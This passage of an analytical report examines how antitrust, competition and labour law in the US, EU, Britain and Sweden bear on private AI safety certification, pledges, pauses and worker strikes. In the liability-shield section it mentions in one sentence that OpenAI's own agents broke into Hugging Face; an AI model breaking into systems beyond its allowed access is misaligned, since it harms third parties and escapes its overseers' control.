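The department publishes its letters and the requests for them, so the developer would read about the pledge before it took effect. This may suit the banks, since a threat works only on a developer that knows about it. The letter's main weakness is that it doesn't stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

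These reviews often take months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. That is too slow for researchers at two companies who find the same dangerous flaw and need to talk that day, but companies that take a year to negotiate a pledge could wait for a review. The department can also move faster. During the 2020 pandemic, it aimed to answer urgent health requests within seven days of receiving the information it needed.

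AI companies had shown little interest in this route by the autumn. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust work, said on 17 September that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one (Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). Law360, however, reported that AI companies had approached federal regulators about a broad exemption. They may have approached a different agency, or done so after Woodward spoke, but either way they were asking for a new rule, not a review of a specific plan.

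### Notifying joint research and standards work

Notification is quicker because the participants don't need an answer from the authorities. A 2004 amendment to the joint-research statute covers organisations that write voluntary standards, including when they check whether products meet those standards. A certifier that writes its own standard could therefore notify the authorities of both the writing and the checking.

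To qualify, the organisation must have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. A Standards Authority run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might fail the balance requirement. The limit on damages protects the organisation but not every company that takes part. If a developer's employee helps write an illegal standard that benefits the developer, the developer can still owe triple damages.

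Notifying the authorities can limit a certifier's damages, but it doesn't make a boycott legal. In the earlier hypothetical, a refusal by buyers cost a developer $1.5 billion. If a court found that the standard itself had broken antitrust law, a certifier that had notified the authorities would owe at most $1.5 billion, plus interest and legal fees, instead of $4.5 billion. Buyers who agree to refuse a developer would still face the full $4.5 billion, because they aren't writing a standard.

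Just Security says notification is generally unavailable to AI developers because their safety work moves too fast for formal contracts. This matters less for certification, which needs written contracts anyway. The statute also excludes limits on output, which is a more serious problem for an agreement to pause. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis of proposals to slow AI development, concludes that existing safe harbours only partly protect such agreements. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) suggests that Congress amend the statute to allow output limits that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability. The limits would have to be public, temporary and open to review.

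### An agreement for national defence

The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers stronger antitrust protection than any other existing route. Under section 708, the government can bring competitors together to form a voluntary agreement if it finds conditions that may directly threaten national defence. The attorney general must consult the FTC's chairman and find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies that can prove they kept to the agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, including those by private plaintiffs.

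The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of masks, medicines and other pandemic goods. It held a public meeting on the plan in May, and the agreement took effect in August.

In principle, cloud companies could use such an agreement to withhold computing power from a developer whose model had failed a test of whether it would help with biological weapons. They would have more trouble defending a refusal based on how the developer treats whistleblowers, which is less closely connected to national defence.

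The companies can't start the process without the government. Officials would also sponsor the agreement and could shape its terms, which might worry a developer, given how the Pentagon treated Anthropic's limits on military use. The present administration seems unlikely to offer to sponsor an agreement. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He called this his personal opinion and said the president would set AI policy.

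### A bill to protect safety cooperation

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced the bipartisan Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect developers that share information, help one another or jointly delay a model to address certain dangers. These include help with biological or cyber weapons, serious threats to infrastructure, loss of the ability to oversee or switch off AI, and the theft of models by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran.

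If a competitor sued a developer, the developer would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and exclusively to address one of the listed risks. Developers would have to notify the Justice Department before jointly delaying a model, and the department could ask a court to stop them if the delay was likely to increase the danger.

The bill would suit a scheme in which developers pause after a failed test. The word "exclusively" could still cause trouble, because a developer that had fallen behind would gain commercially from a shared pause, and its competitors' emails might show that they had noticed this gain. The bill is less suited to a buyers' pledge or a refusal by cloud companies, because the protected activities, as Just Security describes them, don't include cutting a developer off.

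The best evidence the bill's supporters have that antitrust law deters useful cooperation concerns distillation, in which one laboratory trains a model on another's outputs. US developers accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale through deceptive accounts. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter it. The Just Security article isn't neutral, because it was written by people who helped develop the bill, but it concedes that competition and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating.

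Congress has passed a law like this before. The Justice Department and the FTC said in April 2014 that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies still worried because the statement didn't bind private plaintiffs, and in December 2015 Congress added a statutory exemption. The AI bill would have to move faster to affect the models now in development. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, noted at the start of December that Congress had passed no new law since the industry's appeals in September.

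### The inquiry into new guidance

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidance for companies on working with competitors, which dated from 2000, without replacing it. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. On 23 February 2026, the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance. Comments were originally due by 24 April, though some organisations filed in late May.

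Most of the comments that discuss AI safety favour some protection for collaboration on it. Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, argues in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* that common safety tests and incident reports usually help competition, because they reduce uncertainty for customers and smaller developers. Abbott would remove the protection from groups that fix prices, swap sensitive information they don't need, or exclude competitors without a technical reason. A certifier that refused all open-weight models would therefore need a technical reason to keep the protection. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, asked for a safe harbour that covers both security against attackers and a model's own failures, arguing that cooperation within the industry would reduce the need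 for regulation.

The commenters disagree about whether the largest companies should benefit. The International Center for Law & Economics would restore a safe harbour for collaborators whose combined market share is at most 20%, or 25% for joint research. In its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ’s Request for Comment* (2026), a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, supports protecting shared safety evaluations and reports of misuse. But it would exclude companies with market power in concentrated industries, and it warns that large companies can use standards to shut out smaller ones. Either rule could easily exclude the founders of the planned Standards Authority, whose models carry the greatest risks.

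A safe harbour based on market share would also do little for a buyers' pledge. Buyers with a small market share could cooperate safely but could hardly threaten a developer, while a group large enough to threaten one would probably exceed the limit. The American Antitrust Institute (2026) considers the agencies' past limits too permissive for groups of buyers. It cites European findings that buyers with as little as 10% to 20% of a market can distort competition among their suppliers.

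The institute opposes all safe harbours, arguing that powerful companies will arrange their affairs to exploit them. It also sees no evidence that antitrust law deters good collaborations, since they are common and the agencies rarely sue over them. The Frontier Model Forum's testimony is some evidence that the law does deter them, although the forum's members would benefit from weaker rules. The rarity of lawsuits doesn't settle the question, because a company whose lawyers forbid a conversation gives no one a reason to sue over it.

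Neither agency appears to have issued new guidelines by early December. Woodward said in September that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity statement for AI. Most antitrust experts on a November panel for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or faster review letters. One panellist warned that even in guidance, the agencies shouldn't weigh safety against lost competition, because the Supreme Court had arguably ruled that out in the engineers' case.

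Former officials from the other party haven't favored an exemption either. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that companies don't need one for legitimate safety work because the law doesn't prohibit such work. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that private plaintiffs may sue anyway. Courts may find official guidance persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

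### A liability shield for certified developers

Customers and suppliers don't have to agree on anything if the law itself rewards certified developers, so there is no boycott to defend. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protection from lawsuits as the reward. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI.

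Under his proposal, the government would license and supervise private certifiers. A developer could choose to join, and a certifier would then audit it every year against a higher standard of care than the law normally requires. In return, if a customer misused one of the developer's models, victims could not bring tort claims (claims for damages over wrongs such as negligence) against the developer. The developer would lose this protection if its certification were revoked.

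Ball would certify the company rather than each model. Developers update their models almost weekly, and a threshold that covers only the most advanced models today will cover many ordinary ones in a few years. Certifying the company would also cover models that only its own staff use, which a customer's contract is unlikely to cover.

The value of the shield depends on how much the developer fears a lawsuit. If it sees a 2% chance each year of a $50 billion judgment over misuse by a customer, the shield is worth $1 billion a year, nearly twice the $0.55 billion that compliance cost in the earlier hypothetical. If it puts the chance at 1%, the shield is worth only $0.5 billion, and a developer that cares only about money won't join. Both percentages are guesses, because courts have rarely had to decide when an AI developer is liable for a customer's crime.

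The shield is also least valuable against the largest disasters. A company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, even if it causes $1 trillion in damage, so it gains little from protection against the other $900 billion.

The shield would shift losses from developers to victims. If a criminal used a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, the injured patients could sue the criminal, who might be penniless or abroad, but not the developer. They might try to sue the certifier, unless the law protected certifiers too. The developer would stay liable for harm its model caused without customer misuse, so the scheme would not have protected OpenAI when its own agents broke into Hugging Face.

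A 2025 draft of California's SB 813 closely resembled Ball's design. The state attorney general would have approved private bodies for renewable three-year terms, and developers they certified would have had a defence against some claims for injury and property damage. Another California bill, AB 1405, as proposed in 2025, would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency and follow independence rules. This would help buyers choose between auditors, but developers would lose nothing by not hiring one.

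A state's approval doesn't automatically protect a certifier from federal antitrust law. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the board had no immunity because dentists controlled it and state officials didn't actively supervise it. If AI developers controlled a California certifier, state officials would have to review its decisions and be able to overturn them for it to be immune.

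### Why FINRA can expel a broker

Most brokers must belong to FINRA, Hassabis's model for an AI standards body, so expulsion is a much harsher penalty than the loss of a liability shield. The law also puts FINRA under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves its rules, can change them and hears appeals against its penalties. A broker that loses its appeal at the SEC can go to a federal appeals court.

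This supervision explains much of FINRA's protection from antitrust law. The New York Stock Exchange lost *Silver*, a case over a broker's telephone lines, at a time when the SEC had no power to review how an exchange treated an individual broker. The Supreme Court held that securities law displaced antitrust law only to "the minimum extent necessary". The exchange won *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), a case over its fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC power over them and the SEC had used it.

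If a statute made an AI certifier's certificate compulsory, a government agency would therefore also have to review the certifier's rules and hear appeals from developers the certifier rejected.

The agency might have to act before a suspension took effect. In 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the broker Alpine Securities until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The judges thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body can't put a company out of business without prior government review. If the same rule applied to AI, a certifier that found a dangerous model could not immediately shut its developer down. It would need an agency that could decide within days, or one with its own power to order an emergency halt. This is less of a problem for Ball's proposal, because a developer that loses its certificate can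 stay in business.

In a second essay on 30 November, Dario Amodei moved towards mandatory oversight, suggesting that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the laboratories. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and the government could block training or releases. The waiting period would cover a developer's own use of its models and give evaluators far more time than the four days SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra.

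### Capture and lenient certifiers

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed cost of audits, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. His objection applies most strongly to a law that covers every developer. A cut-off based on revenue or research spending, as in Anthropic's earlier transparency proposal, would exempt most of the companies Sacks has in mind.

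Ball responds to such concerns by proposing voluntary certification aimed at the few companies at the frontier. A start-up that can't afford an audit would face the same liability as today. Insurers might still charge it more than a certified competitor, and cautious customers might prefer the competitor, but it could sell its models without the certifier's permission.

He also opposes a single central regulator, on practical and political grounds. He would let the government license as many certifiers as it saw fit, so that they could try out different standards and ways of checking them. This would avoid the closed list of three firms, one fault of the credit-rating system that Aidan Gomez criticised. A company that wanted to weaken the rules would have to influence several certifiers instead of one.

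But several certifiers can also compete by being lenient. Suppose the shield is worth $1 billion a year whichever certifier a developer uses. A strict certifier's rules cost the developer $550 million to follow, while a lenient one's cost $50 million. The developer saves $500 million by choosing the lenient one.

Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, and the government's power over licences is the most important. If the government revokes a lenient certifier's licence and the certifier's clients lose their protection for that year, the developer loses $1 billion. Even then, the developer does better with the strict certifier only if it thinks the chance of revocation is above 50%. The threat would be stronger if developers also lost protection for accidents that had already happened. But a government might hesitate to revoke a licence if doing so exposed several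 of the country's largest companies to lawsuits at once.

A minimum standard for all certifiers would narrow the gap in cost, although it would leave less room for experiments. The government could also assign developers to certifiers at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did with factories and auditors. Developers could then no longer choose a lenient certifier, but certifiers would no longer compete for clients, and Ball is counting on that competition to improve their methods. The government would have to repeat some of the tests itself to find out which certifiers did good work. There are so few frontier developers that it could check every one.

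## The law in Britain, the European Union and Sweden

AI developers sell their models in most of the world, so leverage for a certification scheme could also come from outside the United States. European competition law forbids many joint refusals to deal, but the companies involved can argue that their refusal does more good than harm. A British union, like a US one, takes a large legal risk if it organises strikes at a developer's customers or suppliers, while Swedish unions do this lawfully.

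### Standards under EU competition law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition. The European Commission, which enforces the rule, need not prove the effects of agreements that are harmful by their nature, such as price-fixing. Lawyers call these restrictions "by object". They resemble per se offences in the United States, except that companies may still defend them under Article 101(3). To do so, companies must prove that the agreement brings benefits such as technical progress, that consumers receive a fair share, that the restriction is indispensable and that enough competition survives. Few by-object restrictions pass this test.

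Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors, a joint standard normally raises no problem if all competitors in the affected market can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody is obliged to comply, and everyone has access to the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A standard that misses a condition isn't automatically illegal, but the companies then have to examine its effects.

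The Standards Authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could easily publish its standard for everyone to use. It would have more trouble with participation if Meta and the developers of open-weight models had no vote on thresholds that might later apply to them. The Commission also warns against giving one body the exclusive right to test compliance, so a standard that several certifiers can apply is legally safer. It accepts exclusivity for a limited time if, for example, the body needs to recover high start-up costs.

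One example in the guidelines resembles the US case of the burner that couldn't get gas. If a national association of manufacturers sets a standard and presses others not to sell products that fail it, the Commission regards that as a restriction by object.

The rules are somewhat more lenient for sustainability standards. Companies may bind themselves to such a standard, as long as they put no direct or indirect obligation on outsiders and remain free to exceed it. The procedure must be open, outsiders must have access to the result, and the participants may exchange only the sensitive information they need. Either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants' combined share must be at most 20% in every affected market.

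The Commission's list of sustainability goals doesn't mention AI safety, but it is open-ended and includes human rights and resilient infrastructure, so a test of whether a model can break into hospital networks might qualify. A buyers' pledge would still fit badly, because its purpose is to make outsiders comply.

The guidelines are more helpful to a certifier that only publishes information. Companies may set up a shared database of suppliers with good or bad practices if the agreement doesn't require or forbid them to buy from anyone listed. A public register of certified developers could work the same way.

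### Lawyers, swimmers and football clubs

Some restrictive rules fall outside Article 101 because they serve a legitimate aim. The Dutch bar forbade lawyers to form partnerships with accountants, which kept a useful combined service off the market. In *Wouters* (2002), the European Court of Justice upheld the ban because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of the profession, including lawyers' independence and duty of secrecy.

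The court applied the same reasoning to sport in *Meca-Medina* (2006). Two long-distance swimmers, banned after testing positive for a steroid, argued that the anti-doping rules restricted competition between athletes. The court held that competition law applied to the rules, but that the rules were meant to keep sport fair and went no further than necessary.

This looks promising for a professional code that forbids engineers from building unsafe AI. The Dutch bar could rely on an aim other than competition, whereas US courts did not let the engineers in *Professional Engineers* argue that competition endangered the public.

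But the court narrowed the exception in December 2023. Twelve football clubs had announced a European Super League, and the governing bodies FIFA and UEFA threatened to exclude the clubs and their players from official competitions. In *European Superleague Company*, the court held that the reasoning in *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina* doesn't apply to restrictions by object, so the parties to such an agreement must meet the stricter conditions of Article 101(3).

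An agreement among developers to pause training would probably be a restriction by object because it limits output, so the developers couldn't rely on *Wouters*. Engineers might still be able to rely on it to defend a code that set ethical rules for their profession and wasn't meant to shut anyone out.

The football case also matters to a certifier that developers control. FIFA and UEFA ran competitions and also decided whether rivals could start their own. The court held that such a body needs transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria for approving rivals, and proportionate penalties. Without them, the power to approve competitors can itself be a restriction by object.

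### Would a refusal to buy uncertified AI pass?

A precedent from Slovakia would count against cloud companies that jointly cut off a developer. In 2007 three Slovak banks agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech company that competed with them in currency exchange and needed local accounts to operate. The banks argued that Akcenta was trading in Slovakia illegally. In *Slovenská sporiteľňa* (2013), the Court of Justice held that this made no difference, because public authorities, not competitors, are responsible for enforcing the law.

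Ordinary buyers are in a better position, since they don't compete with the developer. A court would probably look at the effects of their pledge, including how much of the market they represent. The Commission thinks market power is unlikely in joint purchasing if the participants together have no more than 15% of either the market where they buy or the market where they sell. Buyers within that limit could probably make a pledge safely, but a group large enough to threaten a developer would probably have to justify its pledge under Article 101(3).

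The most encouraging precedent is the Commission's 1999 exemption of an agreement between washing machine manufacturers. In the late 1990s, manufacturers with more than 90% of European sales agreed to stop making and importing the least efficient models. The Commission estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost, and households would also recover the higher price through lower electricity bills.

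AI safety differs because many of the people it protects are not customers. Suppose a pledge raises the cost of AI by €2 a year for each of 100 million European users, or €200 million in total. It also prevents €600 million of expected damage from cyberattacks, spread evenly over 450 million people. The users' share of the benefit is

€600 million × 100/450 ≈ €133 million

Europe gains €400 million overall, but the users are €67 million worse off. Under its guidelines, the Commission lets companies count benefits to society only to the extent that they reach consumers in the affected market and make up for the harm there. The pledge would therefore fail unless users gained more than other people, perhaps because the attacks mainly hit businesses that use AI.

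The buyers would also have to show that they needed a binding promise. If a public register and separate decisions by each buyer would achieve the same result, the promise isn't indispensable. A joint refusal to buy uncertified AI could pass, but its organisers would need evidence they are unlikely to have in advance.

### Britain's rules on green agreements

British competition law has almost the same prohibition and exemption, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) counts some public benefits more generously. Under its Green Agreements Guidance of October 2023, companies with an agreement to fight climate change may count the benefits to all UK consumers, including those who never buy the product. If that rule applied to the AI example, the companies could weigh the whole €600 million against the cost of €200 million.

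This approach doesn't apply to AI safety certification, because the CMA confined it to climate change. For other environmental agreements, the CMA looks mainly at consumers in the affected market, and agreements with purely social aims fall outside the guidance. The CMA treated climate change separately because of the scale and urgency of the threat. AI safety campaigners describe their subject in the same terms, but the CMA would have to extend the rule before a certifier could use it.

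Companies can discuss a green agreement with the CMA beforehand, and the CMA won't fine them if it raises no concerns or they address those it raises. The Fairtrade Foundation used this procedure for a plan for supermarkets to commit to buying additional Fairtrade bananas, coffee and cocoa. In November 2023 the CMA said it did not expect to act against the plan. Promising to buy more certified goods is less restrictive than refusing to buy uncertified ones, so AI buyers might begin by committing to a minimum share of certified models.

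British courts may consider EU rulings made since Brexit but needn't follow them. A British court could therefore apply *Wouters* more generously than the Court of Justice now does.

### What British workers may strike over

A British union that calls a strike is usually persuading employees to break their contracts, and the employer could sue the union for this. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 protects the union if it acts "in contemplation or furtherance of a trade dispute". The dispute must be between workers and their own employer, and must relate "wholly or mainly" to matters listed in the Act, including terms of employment, dismissals, the allocation of work and the procedures for negotiating them.

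British courts have repeatedly distinguished trade disputes from political ones. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal held in *BBC v Hearn* that this was not a trade dispute. In *Mercury Communications v Scott-Garner* (1983), telephone engineers refused to connect a new private company to British Telecom's network. They feared for their jobs, but the same court found that the dispute was mainly about the government's policy of opening the industry to competition. Cloud engineers who refused to connect an uncertified developer would have much the same difficulty showing that theirs was a trade dispute, even though their own employer ran the network.

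Secondary action has no legal protection outside a narrow exception for lawful picketing. If staff at a developer strike, their union can't call a strike at the developer's cloud supplier in support. In *RMT v United Kingdom* (2014), a rail union challenged this ban after a small group of its members at the contractor Hydrex struck over pay without support from workers at another company. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the ban interfered with freedom of association but held that Parliament was entitled to impose it.

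The Employment Rights Act 2025 made strikes easier to organise. It cut the notice a union must give from 14 days to 10, extended the validity of a strike vote from six months to 12, and removed a 12-week limit on strikers' main protection against dismissal. It kept the definition of a trade dispute and the ban on secondary action, so it did not widen the permitted aims of strikes.

The Act also lets unions into workplaces to recruit. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reports that this right took effect at the end of October and that employers that keep refusing can be fined up to £500,000. Google then agreed to admit the union Prospect to its UK offices, where more than 7,000 people work. Prospect had made a similar deal with Meta in September. Neither deal recognises Prospect for collective bargaining, and other unions are organising Google DeepMind's staff.

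### The vote at Google DeepMind

Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that only existing members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) took part in the May 2026 vote to unionise DeepMind's UK staff, and that 98% backed a request for recognition. The union published no turnout, so the result is weak evidence of other employees' views.

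The immediate cause was Google's deal with the Pentagon on classified work. The employees wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries, and to restore a promise, which it had dropped in February 2025, not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. They also asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

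Some staff were prepared to hold a "research strike" if Google ignored them. They would stop doing work likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini, Google's AI assistant, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. One employee told The National that staff would discuss such a strike if negotiations failed.

The unions CWU and Unite gave Google ten working days to respond. Google replied that there had been "no vote to unionize" among the staff as a whole. On 19 May DeepMind's management rejected voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through Acas, the public conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

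By 1 December the staff were still waiting for a formal ballot. Steinhorn (2026) writes in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the union would represent about 1,200 people in London if more of them voted yes than no. Organisers hope more than half will vote. There is no sign that a research strike has taken place. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who helped organise the union before resigning in October, said afterwards, "We should have gone on strike this year" (HR NEWS, *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*).

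Liguori's departure may have led DeepMind to reconsider a clause in its contract for researchers that bars them for life from disparaging the company. She published the contract, and Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend the clause. Amending it would also help a certifier, because staff who fear breaching such a clause are less likely to report a skipped test.

### The demands under the trade-dispute test

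Even a clear victory in the ballot wouldn't oblige Google to negotiate over the Pentagon, because statutory recognition only requires an employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that business strategy and corporate governance are understood to be out of scope, and employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind takes a similar position.

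The right to strike covers more subjects and doesn't depend on recognition, but a strike to end Google's military contracts would almost certainly fail the test, because the dispute would be about whom Google sells to. The broadcasters who objected to South Africa lost for a similar reason. A strike to restore the old promise on weapons would have the same weakness. An ethics body that reviewed contracts would also fall outside the statutory list, though one that heard employees' complaints about their own assignments might qualify.

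The right to refuse projects is the strongest demand. In *P v NASUWT* (2003), teachers had voted not to teach a disruptive boy whom their school had readmitted. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that the disagreement was a trade dispute because it concerned what the teachers' jobs required them to do. DeepMind's researchers could argue that their dispute is also about what work their employer can require.

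Google would argue that the contract term is a pretext. In *Universe Tankships v Monrovia* (1982), Lord Cross warned that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute by demanding that the employer write the union's wishes into employment contracts. Google's lawyers would also quote the CWU officer who called on staff to make Google "stop circling the ethical drain of military-industrial contracts". The union would have a good chance only if its main demand were the right to refuse and it were willing to settle once Google granted that right, even if the military contracts continued.

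British law suits a research strike better than US law does. American employees who refuse part of their work usually lose their legal protection, but a British union can ballot its members on "action short of a strike", and the law protects those who take part from dismissal if the action is properly called. Their employer may still refuse to pay them. In *Wiluszynski v Tower Hamlets* (1989), a council officer who did all his work except answer councillors' enquiries lost his whole salary for five weeks.

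If the union misjudged the test, Google could ask a court to stop the action within days. Damages are a smaller worry than in the United States. British law caps them at £1 million per claim for an unlawful strike by the largest unions, while the American cloud engineers in the earlier hypothetical strike risked a claim for about $77 million.

### The Swedish unions and Tesla

The Swedish constitution protects industrial action unless a law or an agreement restricts it. A union that has signed a collective agreement normally may not take industrial action while the agreement lasts, but it may still strike in sympathy with another union whose own action is lawful. Dockworkers with no complaint against their employer can therefore refuse to handle another company's goods.

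Sweden has no statutory minimum wage, and collective agreements cover about nine in ten employees. Tesla refused to sign one for its mechanics, so on 27 October 2023 the metalworkers' union IF Metall called them out on strike, and other workers soon joined in.

| Who refused | What they refused to do |
|---|---|
| Dockworkers | Unload Teslas at Swedish ports |
| Electricians | Service Tesla's workshops and charging stations |
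| Postal workers | Deliver Tesla's post, including licence plates |
| Cleaners | Clean Tesla's workshops |
| Metalworkers at the aluminium company Hydro | Make components for Tesla |
| Transport workers in Denmark, Norway and Finland | Handle Teslas bound for Sweden |

Tesla got around most of this. It kept its workshops open with replacements and employees who hadn't gone on strike, and brought in cars by road. It sued over the licence plates. A court declined to order the postal company to deliver them while the case continued, but Tesla still got plates to its customers. The electricians had a more lasting effect, leaving some new charging stations unconnected to the grid. The Danish fund PensionDanmark sold its Tesla shares because of the dispute.

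After two years, about 70 mechanics were still on strike and Tesla had not signed an agreement. Its Swedish sales fell sharply in 2025, but they also fell in European countries without a strike, where buyers objected to Elon Musk's politics or preferred newer models. The sympathy strikes made business in Sweden more expensive for Tesla, but not enough to make it sign. The company opposes unions everywhere and might fear that an agreement in Sweden would encourage employees elsewhere to seek one.

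### A blockade for a certificate

A certification scheme could use sympathy action in Sweden in a way that US law on secondary boycotts forbids. Meta, for example, has a large data centre in Luleå. Suppose a union asks Meta for a collective agreement that requires it to hold a safety certificate, and calls a strike when Meta refuses. Electricians employed by outside contractors could then decline to service the building.

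The Swedish union might not need members at Meta. In 2006 the hotel and restaurant workers' union blockaded a salad bar in Gothenburg to get a collective agreement, although none of the staff belonged to the union.

The demand for a certificate would be new, and the sympathy action would be lawful only if the original strike was. A Swedish collective agreement must concern the relationship between employer and employees, but the Co-Determination Act of 1976 expressly provides for agreements that give employees a say in how the company runs its business. A clause that let them insist on an outside safety audit might qualify. Adding protection for employees who report faults would be safer, and would also bring the clause closer to the collective agreements on working conditions that the Court of Justice placed outside EU competition law in *Albany* (1999).

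EU rules on free movement are another obstacle. In 2004 Swedish builders blockaded a Latvian company, Laval, that was working on a school near Stockholm, and electricians joined in sympathy. The Court of Justice ruled in 2007 that the blockade violated Laval's freedom to provide services, and a Swedish court later ordered the unions to pay damages. OpenAI and Anthropic serve European customers through Irish companies, and those companies could make a similar argument. Meta would find it harder to make that argument about its permanent data centre in Sweden, but it could move the computing to another country, which is easier than importing cars during a dock strike.
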